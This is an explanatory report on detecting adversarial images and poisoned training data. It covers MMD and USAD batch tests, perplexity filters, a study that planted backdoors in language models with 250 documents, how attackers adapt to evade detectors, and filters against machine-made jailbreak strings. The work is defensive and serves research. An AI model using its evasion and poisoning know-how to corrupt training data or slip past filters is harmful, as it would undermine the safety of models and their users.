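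The check can also be applied to detectors from 2026, such as Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier. On CIFAR-10, the verifier had a false-alarm rate of 5.6%, a miss rate of 57.2% and an ordinary error rate of 7.0%. These rates imply a robust accuracy of about 30% at 8 levels, far below the 79% that classifiers had already reached at 4 levels. The claim is believable, but the performance is modest. Under Tramèr's definition, a robust classifier that never rejects anything also counts as a detector, and the best one in 2020 reached 66% robust accuracy at the same 8 levels. That classifier was a much larger network trained with extra photos, whereas the verifier lets a company keep its existing classifier.

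*Provable Adversarial Detection* makes a stronger claim. Its detector uses a secret key to round each pixel up or down to a nearby prime number, and compares the image's neighbours in the rounded data with its neighbours in the network's activations. In one CIFAR-10 test, the whole system correctly labelled a clean image or blocked an altered one 94.8% of the time. If half the images were altered, the error rates on the two halves add up to 10.4%, which implies a robust accuracy of about 90%.

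The paper lists limits of 4 and 8 levels for this attack. If the limit was 8 levels, the result would imply a classifier whose accuracy at 4 levels is 11 percentage points higher than that of the one Tramèr cites. But the attacker in this test wasn't trying to evade the detector. When attackers did try, knowing everything except the secret key, detection accuracy fell to between 84% and 90% on three datasets. Allowing 5% for ordinary errors, that implies a robust accuracy of roughly 60% to 75%, which no longer looks suspicious at 8 levels. An attacker who obtained the key might do better, so this isn't a worst-case figure.

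### Limits of the argument

The theorem counts a cheque as a failure if any small change to it gets through, even one that no fraudster would find. A detector that catches 98% of attackers using a downloaded tool could have robust accuracy near zero and still save the bank money. Its designers would be wrong only if they claimed the same rate against adaptive attackers.

The proof also requires a metric, a measure of distance in which two steps can't add up to more than the sum of their sizes. The largest change to any colour value and the total change used in these tests are both metrics. Researchers usually measure an adversarial patch, such as a sticker on a stop sign, by the number of adjoining pixels it covers. This isn't a metric, because adding a patch in the left corner and then another in the right corner doesn't produce a single patch of twice the size. Tramèr leaves open whether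 a similar theorem holds for patches.

Another weakness is that the definition doesn't penalize rejecting an altered image. The bank would not want a detector that rejected every photograph with a trace of harmless noise. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, point out that this can lead a system to reject many slightly altered images that it could have labelled correctly. They propose a penalty for rejection that is highest for the smallest changes. Their method reduced the total loss on CIFAR-10 by at least 7.3% under strong adaptive attacks.

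The hardest objection to settle concerns computation. The theorem produces a classifier that is too slow to run, so a good detector would contradict what researchers know about classifiers only if slow classifiers are no more robust than fast ones. Tramèr suspects that the extra computation doesn't make them more robust, because the main obstacle seems to be a shortage of data. On CIFAR-10, existing methods already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training photos but do much worse on new ones. The slow classifier uses no more training data than the detector, and all its extra computation goes into the search it runs after an image arrives.

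In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove that extra computation after the input arrives can help a defender in at least one case. In their task, each valid answer must continue a long chain of calculations. An attacker can feed a finished model its own answers, in encrypted form, until it can't continue the chain, but a defender who computes further after seeing the question can still answer. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and on a task with many valid answers, whereas a cheque has one correct amount. They also cite an evaluation of image classifiers in which defences that did extra work on each input were slower but no more robust than fixed ones against adaptive attackers.

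A detector that fails Tramèr's check could in principle work. But its designers would then have used computation to gain robustness in a way nobody has yet managed for ordinary images, and they should be able to explain how.

### What a credible evaluation reports

The most important result is the detection rate against an adaptive attacker. Vashagh and Razavi-Far designed a separate attack against their verifier and each of the four detectors they compared it with. They also confirmed that the attacks fooled the classifier at least 96.4% of the time and that every altered image stayed within the limit. Without such figures, a high detection rate may only mean that the attack was weak.

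An attack can also fail because the detector gives it no useful gradients. Most attacks use gradients to work out which pixels to change, and some detectors contain steps, such as rounding, that don't provide usable ones. *A Few Large Shifts* replaced such steps with smooth approximations during the attack. It also tried an attack that queries the classifier up to 1,000 times instead of using gradients, but this was only a partial check because the attack didn't target the detector.

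RobustBench's maintainers say that adaptive evaluations are too time-consuming to standardise. The benchmark instead runs the same attacks on every classifier, which is possible because it restricts the kinds of model it accepts. Even these fixed attacks reduced three published classifiers on the 2020 leaderboard to a robust accuracy below 1%.

The evaluation should also give the detection rate at a stated, low false-alarm rate. On CIFAR-10, the verifier caught 39% of adaptive attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate but only 22% at 1%. A bank that receives 100,000 photographs a day would make 5,000 unnecessary checks at the 5% rate and 1,000 at the 1% rate. For this reason, *NeuroTrace* (2026), which looks for attacks in a record of the network's internal activity, reports detection at 1% false alarms, as well as the false-alarm rate needed to catch 95% of attacks.

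An AUROC can't replace these rates, because it summarizes performance across all thresholds and readers can't use it in Tramèr's calculation. He asks authors to report the robust risk with rejection directly.

Precision can also mislead, because it depends on how common attacks are. *Provable Adversarial Detection* reports a precision of 97% in one test. Assuming half of the test images were adversarial, the same detector's precision would be only about 3% on data where one image in 1,000 is adversarial.

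Finally, the tests should cover several datasets and more than one kind of change. The verifier did about equally well on all three datasets when the attacks limited the change to each colour value. Its weakness on CIFAR-10 and SVHN appeared only when the attacks limited the total change. *NeuroTrace* separated attacks from normal inputs perfectly in a malware test, but the paper advises caution because that test covered fewer types of attack than its image tests.

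## Does testing inputs in batches work better?

A detector that judges one photograph at a time has little evidence for each decision. If the bank collects a batch of 50 cheque photographs and compares it with clean ones, an oddity too slight to detect in one picture may become obvious when most of the 50 share it. The detector then tests whether the batch comes from the same distribution as clean data, rather than whether a particular input is adversarial.

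Such tests can detect a window full of adversarial images very reliably, sometimes even when the attacker knows about the test. They do much worse when most of the window is clean. The bank also can't tell from an alarm which photographs caused it, so it has to send the whole window to a clerk, slow down the source, or run a single-input detector on each photograph. Tramèr's theorem covers systems that accept or reject inputs one at a time, so it isn't a reason to doubt a high detection rate on batches.

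### Maximum mean discrepancy

The usual measure of the difference between two groups of inputs is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a kernel, a formula for how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel gives 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they get farther apart, at a speed that depends on a chosen width w:

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / w²)

If x and x′ are two different clean inputs and y and y′ are two different inputs from the window, then

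MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Suppose pairs of clean photographs have an average similarity of 0.60. If pairs from the window and pairs with one photograph from each group also average 0.60, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.60 = 0. If pairs from the window average 0.66 and mixed pairs average 0.55, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.66 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.16.

With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so in principle it can detect any difference. With 50 inputs, though, the estimate varies by chance, and this variation can hide a small difference. The number of inputs needed to detect the difference depends on the kernel.

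### The permutation test

The engineer still needs to know how large an MMD is too large. A permutation test finds the threshold by shuffling the data:

1. Compute the MMD between the reference data and the window.
2. Put all the inputs in one pool, shuffle them, and deal them into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute the MMD between the new groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 100.
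5. Count the shuffled values that are at least as large as the original one. The p-value is (1 + this count) / (1 + number of shuffles). Flag the window if the p-value is 5% or less.

With 100 shuffles, the test flags the window if at most four shuffled values are at least as large as the original. If the window is clean, the original split is no different from a random one, so its MMD is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking. It therefore lands in the top five at most 5/101 of the time, which is just under 5%. This holds for any statistic and any kind of data.

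The test requires independent inputs. If a customer uploads five photographs of the same cheque, they all start in the window, but shuffling scatters them between the groups. The original split then looks more unusual than it should, and false alarms can exceed 5%.

### Does the test detect adversarial examples?

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) reported in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* that testing inputs in batches works better. They reasoned that adversarial examples must have a different distribution from the training data, since the classifier would otherwise label them correctly. They tried a Gaussian kernel on MNIST's handwritten digits, Android apps and measurements from blood samples. They counted a window (batch) size as sufficient only if the test flagged all 200 windows of that size.

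Fifty inputs were enough for the test to detect the fast gradient sign method on all three datasets. The test needed 100 to detect an attack that changed about 20 pixels of each digit, or 50 when the researchers compared digits only within the same class. Even with 500 digits, it failed to detect an attack that changed one pixel on average to fool a decision tree.

Many of these attacks were crude. The 50-digit result came from an attack that changed pixels by up to 27.5% of the brightness range. Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with their stronger attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the model. The test failed to flag a set of 100 adversarial digits, even though the attacker didn't know about it. It also failed on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 adversarial photos, one for every photo in the test set. Carlini and Wagner concluded that statistical tests would need significant modification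 to detect adversarial examples. In a footnote, Grosse and colleagues accept that their approach is vulnerable to attacks of this kind.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, replied with such a modification. They first reproduced the failure on CIFAR-10, then blamed it on how earlier researchers had used the test. A Gaussian kernel on pixels is a poor measure of how similar two pictures are, and nobody had tuned its width. Their kernel also compares the activations in the classifier's second-to-last layer:

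k(a, b) = [(1 − c) × similarity of activations + c] × similarity of pixels

The program sets c and the widths of both similarity measures to maximise the expected detection rate on one part of the data, then runs the test on the rest.

Gao and colleagues also pointed out that adversarial examples may not be independent, for instance if an attacker makes four of them from one photo. When they compared two sets of such images, the permutation test raised too many false alarms. To allow for dependence, they replaced the shuffling with a "wild bootstrap", which multiplies the terms of the statistic by random weights that change gradually from one input to the next.

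In a comparison on sets of 500 images, the new test had the highest detection rate against six kinds of attack. However, when the MMD was based on local intrinsic dimensionality or Mahalanobis distances, features that other researchers had used to judge single inputs, the false-alarm rate on natural images was far above 5%.

The two sides tested different things, so both results can be right. Pixels were the wrong thing to compare, and activations work much better. But in this comparison, Gao and colleagues let every colour value change by up to 8 brightness levels, which can add up to a total change of 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average total change of only 0.17 to fool an undefended classifier, so the reply doesn't show that the modified test would have caught the attack that defeated the original.

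Gao and colleagues also argued that an attacker who knows about their test can attack only a version with fixed settings, because the program retunes the kernel for each batch. Images made to fool both the classifier and the fixed version failed to get past the test, and only 61% of them still fooled the classifier. An attacker might still do better by imitating the tuning on his own images.

### USAD

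The modified test still needs a fairly large window. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran it on windows containing only adversarial CIFAR-10 photos. With changes of up to 4 levels, it flagged 83% of windows of 50 photos but only 29% of windows of 10. With changes of at most 1 level, it flagged 19% of windows of 50.

Zhou and colleagues think MMD is poorly suited to the problem because it mainly measures whether the centre of the data has moved. An attack may barely move the centre but change how the data spread around it. They propose two other statistics, both based on the classifier's activations.

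Variance discrepancy (VD) compares how widely the two groups spread. With a Gaussian kernel, the spread V of a group is 1 minus the average similarity between its members, and

VD = (V of the reference data − V of the window)²

In the cheque example, the clean photographs have a spread of 0.40 and those in the window 0.34, so VD is 0.0036.

Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) measures how stable the network's response is. An attack often pushes an image just across the boundary between two labels, where a little noise may change the activations a lot. The program makes 200 copies of each image, adds slight random noise to each, and records how the activations vary in a covariance matrix. It then computes the MMD between the matrices from the window and those from the reference images.

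In a simulation with a two-dimensional classifier, widening the spread of the data raised VD and left PCD at zero. Moving the data closer to the decision boundary raised PCD and left VD almost unchanged. USAD combines the two statistics using the Mahalanobis distance formula, which avoids counting their shared variation twice, and sets its threshold with a permutation test. Adding MMD as a third statistic reduced detection of the smallest attacks from 77% to 61%.

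The main experiments used a ResNet-18 classifier, 100 shuffles and a 5% false-alarm rate, and each result is an average over 1,000 repetitions. The adaptive attacker could see both the classifier and the detector, and adjusted the images to fool the classifier while keeping the detector's statistic low. The table gives the share of fully adversarial windows that each test flagged.

| Test | Attacker | 10 inputs | 30 inputs | 50 inputs |
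|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Unaware | 29% | 65% | 83% |
| VD alone | Unaware | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VD alone | Adaptive | 19% | 42% | 61% |
| PCD alone | Unaware | 49% | 96% | 100% |
| PCD alone | Adaptive | 39% | 77% | 91% |
| USAD | Unaware | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| USAD | Adaptive | 82% | 100% | 100% |

VD appears perfect until an attacker targets it. PCD is weaker without such an attack, but its performance drops much less under one, probably because an image changed only slightly to fool the network tends to stay near a decision boundary. USAD combines the two statistics and withstands attacks better than either alone, because keeping both low is harder for the attacker.

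The 82% may still be too optimistic, because the iterative attacks in these tests took only five steps. In another experiment, the researchers gave an adaptive attacker 200 steps and made it keep the total change to each image small, as Carlini and Wagner do. USAD then flagged only 45% of windows, even with 50 images in each. The total change averaged 0.07, compared with about 0.87 for changing every colour value by 4 levels. A recent single-input detector caught none of these images, so testing in batches did help, but much less than in the main results.

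Zhou and colleagues prove that the detection rate approaches 100% as the window and the reference data both grow, if the attack changes the average spread or the distribution of the noise responses. An attacker who kept both unchanged would evade the test no matter how many images they sent.

### Windows that are mostly clean

In practice, an attacker's images usually arrive mixed with other people's. To test this, Zhou and colleagues took windows of 50 adversarial photos, made by an unaware attacker with changes of up to 4 levels, and replaced some of them with clean photos. The figures below show the share of windows flagged.

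| Adversarial photos out of 50 | USAD | VD alone | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% | 34% |
| 20 | 90% | 99.8% | 20% |
| 10 | 35% | 78% | 5% |
| 0 | 4% | 6% | 4% |

USAD flags ten adversarial photos every time when they fill a window of ten, but only 35% of the time when they share a window with 40 clean photos. VD alone does much better on mixed windows but is easier for an adaptive attacker to evade. An engineer choosing between them has to guess whether mixed windows or adaptive attackers are more likely.

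A larger window helps only up to a point. With n reference inputs and m inputs in the window, the precision of the comparison depends on the effective sample size:

effective sample size = n × m / (n + m)

According to Zhou and colleagues' analysis, if the attacker's share of the window halves, keeping the same detection rate requires about four times the effective sample size. With 100 reference images, the effective size is 33 for a window of 50 and 91 for a window of 1,000. It can't exceed 100 however large the window is, so the reference data have to grow too.

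They measured this with 100 reference images and larger changes, of up to 8 levels. When 10% of the window was adversarial, detection rose from 65% with a window of 50 images to 96% with a window of 1,000. When 5% was adversarial, detection rose from 15% to 40%. When 1% was adversarial, it never exceeded 9%, barely more than the false-alarm rate.

If the bank tests its 100,000 daily cheque photographs in the order they arrive, in windows of 50, about ten of the 2,000 windows will each contain one of the day's ten adversarial photographs. In Zhou and colleagues' test, USAD flagged 5% of windows with one adversarial image in 50, the same rate as for windows with only clean images. The bank would get about 100 alarms a day and find one attack every two days, no better than if it checked 100 windows a day at random. An attacker who knows about the test can keep his photographs in separate windows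 by spacing out his uploads.

The bank could instead test each account's uploads separately. That would expose a fraudster who sends all ten from one account, but he could avoid this by opening ten accounts. An honest customer's photographs tend to come from one phone and show the same handwriting, so they may differ from the reference data for innocent reasons.

### False alarms and harmless changes

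Suppose a larger service receives a million clean queries a day and tests them in windows of 50. At a 5% false-alarm rate, about 1,000 of the 20,000 tests would raise false alarms. If 20 more windows consisted entirely of adversarial images and the test caught them all, only about 2% of the alarms would be real. Precision is low here because adversarial windows are rare, and the same happens in any check for rare faults.

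Each false alarm also covers 50 queries, so the service has to examine or delay 50,000 legitimate queries a day, the same number that a single-input detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag. Briefly checking these queries at $0.10 each would cost $5,000 a day.

The service could lower the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, or about 20 false alarms a day, but it would then need at least 999 shuffles per test and would miss more attacks. The detection rates in the tables above apply only to a 5% false-alarm rate.

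The PCD part of the test took 0.64 seconds with ten queries, 100 reference images and 200 noisy copies of each. A million queries a day, tested in windows of ten, would require 100,000 tests, and this part alone would take about 18 hours of computing. Storing the results for the reference images would save much of that time, and 100 noisy copies worked as well as 200.

All of these figures apply only when clean queries have exactly the same distribution as the reference data. The test can detect any difference that affects its statistic, whether or not an attacker caused it. Grosse and colleagues found that mirrored MNIST digits had an MMD of 0.31 from the training data, slightly more than the 0.28 for digits altered by a mild fast-gradient attack.

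Zhou and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photos that other researchers had collected to resemble CIFAR-10. Nobody had tampered with the photos, yet at the 5% level PCD flagged 7.8% of the windows and VD flagged 9.8%. With a million queries a day, that would mean roughly 1,550 false alarms for PCD or 1,950 for VD, instead of 1,000. CIFAR-10.1 differs only mildly from CIFAR-10, and a new phone camera or a redesigned cheque might have a larger effect. A bigger window would make the problem worse, as large batches do for column tests.

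One remedy is to set the threshold using harmless data that differ a little from the reference data. Zhou and colleagues used CIFAR-10.1 this way, choosing thresholds that flagged only 1% of its windows, and PCD still caught 99.6% of adversarial windows and VD caught 99.9%. But the adversarial windows contained only adversarial images, from an attacker who didn't know about the test. A higher threshold gives an attacker who does know more room to avoid detection. It also accounts only for the kinds of harmless change that the engineer thought to collect.

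After an alarm, someone still has to find the bad inputs. Zhou and colleagues show how to split each statistic into contributions from individual inputs, so a reviewer can check the most suspicious ones first. The 5% guarantee applies to the window as a whole, not to this ranking.

### Vetting training batches

Gao and colleagues suggest using their tests on training data as well. Zhou and colleagues suggest this for their own tests too, and have in mind training data from many outside suppliers, where an attacker might contaminate whole batches.

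In some ways, suppliers' files suit the test better than live queries do. The bank doesn't have to answer within seconds, so it can use large windows, and each file is a natural window. If it tests 200 files a month at the 5% level, it can expect ten false alarms, which a small team could investigate. The test needs activations from a trained classifier, but that classifier may not have to be the one under attack. Gao and colleagues used one network's activations to detect adversarial images made for another.

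But the experiments in both papers used adversarial examples rather than poisoned records. Poisoned records may change the activations in other ways, or hardly at all. If the attacker changes only the labels, a test that compares inputs but doesn't use their labels cannot detect the change. Comparing records separately within each label might reveal some of these changes.

Batch tests also work poorly when good records dilute the bad ones. Koh and colleagues did serious damage by poisoning 3% of the data, and some backdoors need only 1%. When 2% of the images in a window of 1,000 were adversarial, USAD's detection rate was 11%. The test is therefore much better at catching a supplier whose whole file is bad than one who slips a few bad records into a good file.

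A file can also fail because its supplier serves an unusual group, such as seasonal workers. Rejecting the file would then remove the whole group from the training data.

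## Do the same checks work on text for language models?

A language model estimates how likely each next piece of text is, so a defender can use one to measure how unusual a document or prompt is. This catches gibberish easily but misses most fluent text. The rarity of malicious documents in a large web corpus is an even bigger problem than the rarity of faulty files or altered photographs, because an attacker may need only a few hundred documents among hundreds of millions.

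### Perplexity

The usual anomaly score for text is perplexity. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of t tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) × sum over i of log p(token i, given the tokens before it))

Suppose a text has four tokens with probabilities of 1/10, 1/2, 1/20 and 1/4. Their product is 1/1,600, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 1,600, or 6.3. On average, each token was about as hard to predict as a choice among six equally likely ones. Replacing the last token with a random one that has a probability of 1 in 100,000 raises the perplexity to 80. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the same replacement would raise it by only about 1%, so some filters score short stretches of text separately.

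Random strings have very high perplexity because their tokens are unpredictable. GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that researchers often use to measure perplexity, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A long string of tokens drawn at random from that vocabulary will have a perplexity of roughly 50,000 or more. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) points out that perplexity is the best possible statistic for telling uniformly random tokens from text that the model itself would produce. Perplexity does not help against an attacker who writes ordinary sentences.

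Perplexity is also a poor measure of meaning. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), GPT-2 assigns a perplexity of 137 to "This film is good", 237 to "This film is bad" and 1,045 to "This film is goodd". A perplexity filter would therefore be more likely to remove honest film reviews with typing errors than correctly spelled false reviews that somebody had planted in the dataset.

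### A backdoor from 250 documents

Language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, a first stage of training on huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes an online movement that encourages people to publish misleading or corrupted material for future models to learn from.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents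 in the training data. They ran each combination three times, with some variation in the amount of clean data, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. An attack counted as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

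The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 or 500 on models of every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean data they are trained on.

In two other experiments, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data. In one, the trigger made an existing model switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers planted a backdoor during fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training that adapts a model to a task.

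Anthropic's summary limits the finding to simple backdoors and low-stakes behaviours. In the paper, backdoors planted in pretraining did not survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, though other researchers have seen some backdoors survive it. The finding therefore does not show that 250 documents would be enough to make a commercial chatbot do something dangerous.

Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents straight into the training data and left tests of filtering to future work. Their documents with random tokens would probably have been easy to flag. If 125 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 20 and the 650 random tokens after them have a perplexity of 50,000, the whole document scores about 14,000. The German text in the other experiment was a translation of ordinary writing, so it would look much less strange. Souly and colleagues also warn that flagging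 high-perplexity text may cause false alarms, because real data contain many anomalies.

### Finding 250 documents among 200 million

The largest model in the study trained on 260 billion tokens. If the average document has 1,300 tokens, that is 200 million documents. Suppose a filter did better than most of the detectors described so far, catching 99% of planted documents and wrongly flagging 0.1% of legitimate ones.

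| | Documents | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 250 | about 247 |
| Legitimate | 199,999,750 | about 200,000 |

About one flag in 800 is real. One person would need more than a year and a half of full-time work to read all the flagged documents at a minute each. For half of the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 800,000.

You couldn't even tell from the number of flags that an attack had taken place. If false alarms were independent, their total would typically vary by about 450 from one clean corpus to the next, which is more than the 247 flags the attack adds. A larger corpus makes this worse, because with two billion documents the filter would raise two million false alarms and still find the same 247 planted documents.

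But a developer who only wants a clean model doesn't have to read the flagged documents. Deleting them all would remove 0.1% of the corpus and leave two or three planted documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed in the study. The loss could still be serious for people whose writing the filter flags as unusual, such as speakers of minority dialects.

The attacker can respond by planting more:

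documents to plant = 250 / (1 − detection rate)

An attacker who needs 250 documents to survive a filter must submit 500 if the filter detects 50% of them, 2,500 if it detects 90%, and 25,000 if it detects 99%. A filter can therefore make an attack much harder without ever identifying the attack, but only while its detection rate holds against an attacker who adapts to the filter.

Fine-tuning data are easier to check. If 250 of 10,000 records are poisoned, the same filter raises about ten false alarms, and 96% of the records it flags are poisoned.

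### What recent detectors find

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, look for poisoned fine-tuning records by examining each record's gradient. For one layer of the network, a record's gradient is a large grid of numbers. A standard method called singular value decomposition breaks the grid into separate patterns and measures the strength of each. GradSentry takes the 16 strongest patterns, works out each one's share pⱼ of their total strength, and computes

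score = −(sum over j of pⱼ × log pⱼ) / log 16

The score is 0 if one pattern has all the strength and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues reason that an ordinary record mostly reinforces what the model already does. They argue that a poisoned record's gradient spreads over more patterns because the model has to learn both the task and the link between trigger and response.

GradSentry found every poisoned record in four question-and-answer datasets that were about 10% poisoned, and the backdoors no longer worked after training on the remaining records. On one dataset, WebQA, its F1 scores were only 70 to 73, so 54% to 58% of the flagged records were poisoned. That implies a false-alarm rate of about 7% to 10%. A developer can do without that many fine-tuning records, but in a corpus of 200 million documents, a 7% false-alarm rate would flag about 14 million clean ones.

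The method also sets its threshold using a gap between two groups of scores. Zhao and colleagues varied the poisoned share from 1% to 90%, but in the web example it is about 0.0001%. The poisoned records would therefore not form a visible second group, and the program would fall back on a fixed threshold. Speed might be less of a problem, since the method takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per record, though web documents are usually longer than the questions in these tests.

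The same study tested ONION, an older defence that deletes words from an input if they raise its perplexity. On WebQA, ONION cut the success rate of a backdoor triggered by a rare word from 85% to 6%. When the trigger was a biblical writing style, the rate fell only from 99% to 93%, because no single word was out of place. On the other three datasets, ONION often failed against inserted words and sentences too.

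Poisoned text can look more normal than clean text. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) studied training data that was offered as a way to raise models' scores on standard tests, and found that the poisoned examples had a lower median perplexity than the clean ones. With false alarms capped at 5%, a filter for high perplexity did worse than flagging 5% of the examples at random would have. It caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples for one general-knowledge test, and none of those whose trigger was a meaning rather than a fixed string.

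A filter that flagged high-loss examples did even worse. After two rounds of training on the data, the model fitted the poisoned examples so well that the filter's AUROC was between 0 and 0.03. Flagging low-loss examples instead would have separated the poisoned examples from the clean ones almost perfectly. But the engineer would have to know in advance whether to flag high or low losses, and a real corpus also contains plenty of legitimate text that is easy to predict, such as copyright notices.

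Other recent results are also discouraging. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three text anomaly detectors and a language model judge on fluent poisoned records, and most configurations found none of them. *TraceGuard* (2026) tested its own filter on unpoisoned image captions, and the filter still removed 5% to 10% of the data in single-source collections and 20% in a mixed one. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that survived all 11 defences applied to the data, and recommends examining the trained model as well. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) does this for text summarisation models, on the grounds that searching large datasets for poisoned records is resource-intensive and impractical.

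### What ordinary web filters do to planted text

Developers already filter web text for quality, and these filters might also remove poisoned text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured how often text planted in public comment sections would reach a training corpus. They replaced the comments in saved copies of web pages, rather than posting on live websites, and ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training corpus.

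About 3.4% of pages had comments, and 72% of the planted comments survived plain-text extraction. Of the pages that got this far, 5.5% passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives a 0.13% chance that planting text on a random page would succeed. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus.

The filters removed 94.5% of the pages with planted comments, but they also removed 92.8% of the same kind of page with the original comments. They were rejecting pages with comments in general, and hardly distinguished planted comments from original ones. The filters work on whole documents, while a planted comment averaged fewer than 40 words.

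Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims.

Such claims can influence a model, though later training may undo much of the effect. The researchers trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival. When this text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% without the planted text. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the figures were 54.0% with the planted text and 51.3% without it.

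### Provenance and cryptographic hashes

A developer can also check where a document came from and whether anyone has changed it since. Provenance is the record of its origin and history, such as the website, the collection date and who could edit the page. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. With a function such as SHA-256, changing a single pixel or letter produces a completely different fingerprint.

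*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) recommends using hashes to protect against the expired-domain attack described earlier. The maintainers of a list of image addresses compute a hash of each image when they first collect it. Anyone who downloads the image later computes the hash again and discards the image if the two differ. This detects a replacement even if it looks completely ordinary. Six of the ten collections in the study have since published hashes.

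However, websites often resize or recompress their images, and a hash check can't distinguish these changes from an attack. When Carlini and colleagues checked a 2018 collection of 3.3 million images five years later, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard 62% of the images still online. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can craft an image to match a given hash.

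Hashes also can't detect planted text that was already in a page when the page entered the collection, because the hash will still match. The table compares what each method can reveal.

| What happened | Statistical check | Hash | Provenance record |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker replaced an image after collection | Only if the new image looks odd | Reveals the change | May show that the domain changed hands |
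| A website recompressed an image | Usually raises no alarm | Raises a false alarm | Usually raises no alarm |
| A page contained gibberish from the start | Often reveals it | Reveals nothing | Helps only if the source is suspect |
| A page contained a fluent false claim from the start | Rarely reveals it | Reveals nothing | Helps only if the source is suspect |

Carlini and colleagues see no simple solution to poisoning in Common Crawl, the web archive used to train many language models. There is no trusted original to compare it with, and web pages change so often for innocent reasons that a change is little evidence of an attack. They suggest trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to plant it on many of them.

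Wikipedia is easier to protect because volunteers already look for bad edits. Carlini and colleagues propose taking snapshots of articles in random order, so that an attacker can't time an edit, or holding each snapshot back while trusted moderators correct it. They estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits that volunteers undo from 50% to 90%. This works less well for languages with few moderators, or for changes that look correct to a human reader.

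Graf and colleagues suggest using provenance to treat comments differently from the main text of a page. A developer could remove the comments, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, or compare two snapshots of a page and flag new comments. Graf and colleagues haven't tested these ideas. All three would also affect honest commenters, but none depends on the planted text looking strange.

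### Filters on prompts

Perplexity filters first attracted attention as a way to screen prompts, the text that users send to a chatbot. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but in 2023 researchers published an automated way to find strings of odd characters that often made a chatbot comply when a user added them to such a request. The strings looked like gibberish, so they seemed an ideal target for an anomaly detector.

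*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of about 1,400 of these machine-made prompts and 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90% of the machine-made prompts scored above 1,000. But some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the machine-made ones, particularly short prompts and those containing code, mathematics, spelling mistakes or languages other than English.

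The attacks were long, while many of the ordinary prompts with very high perplexity were short. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. It caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks in the test set, and its overall scores imply at most one or two false alarms among about 26,000 ordinary prompts. It caught none of the 23 attacks written by people, which read like normal text.

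*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested a plain filter and a windowed one that scores ten tokens at a time. Both caught essentially all of the machine-made strings on five chatbots. The plain filter wrongly flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter 8.9%, though with one chatbot the windowed filter flagged 16%.

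Jain and colleagues call dropping so many legitimate prompts untenable, but suggest that a service could pass flagged prompts to another defence, such as one that rewords the prompt before the chatbot answers.

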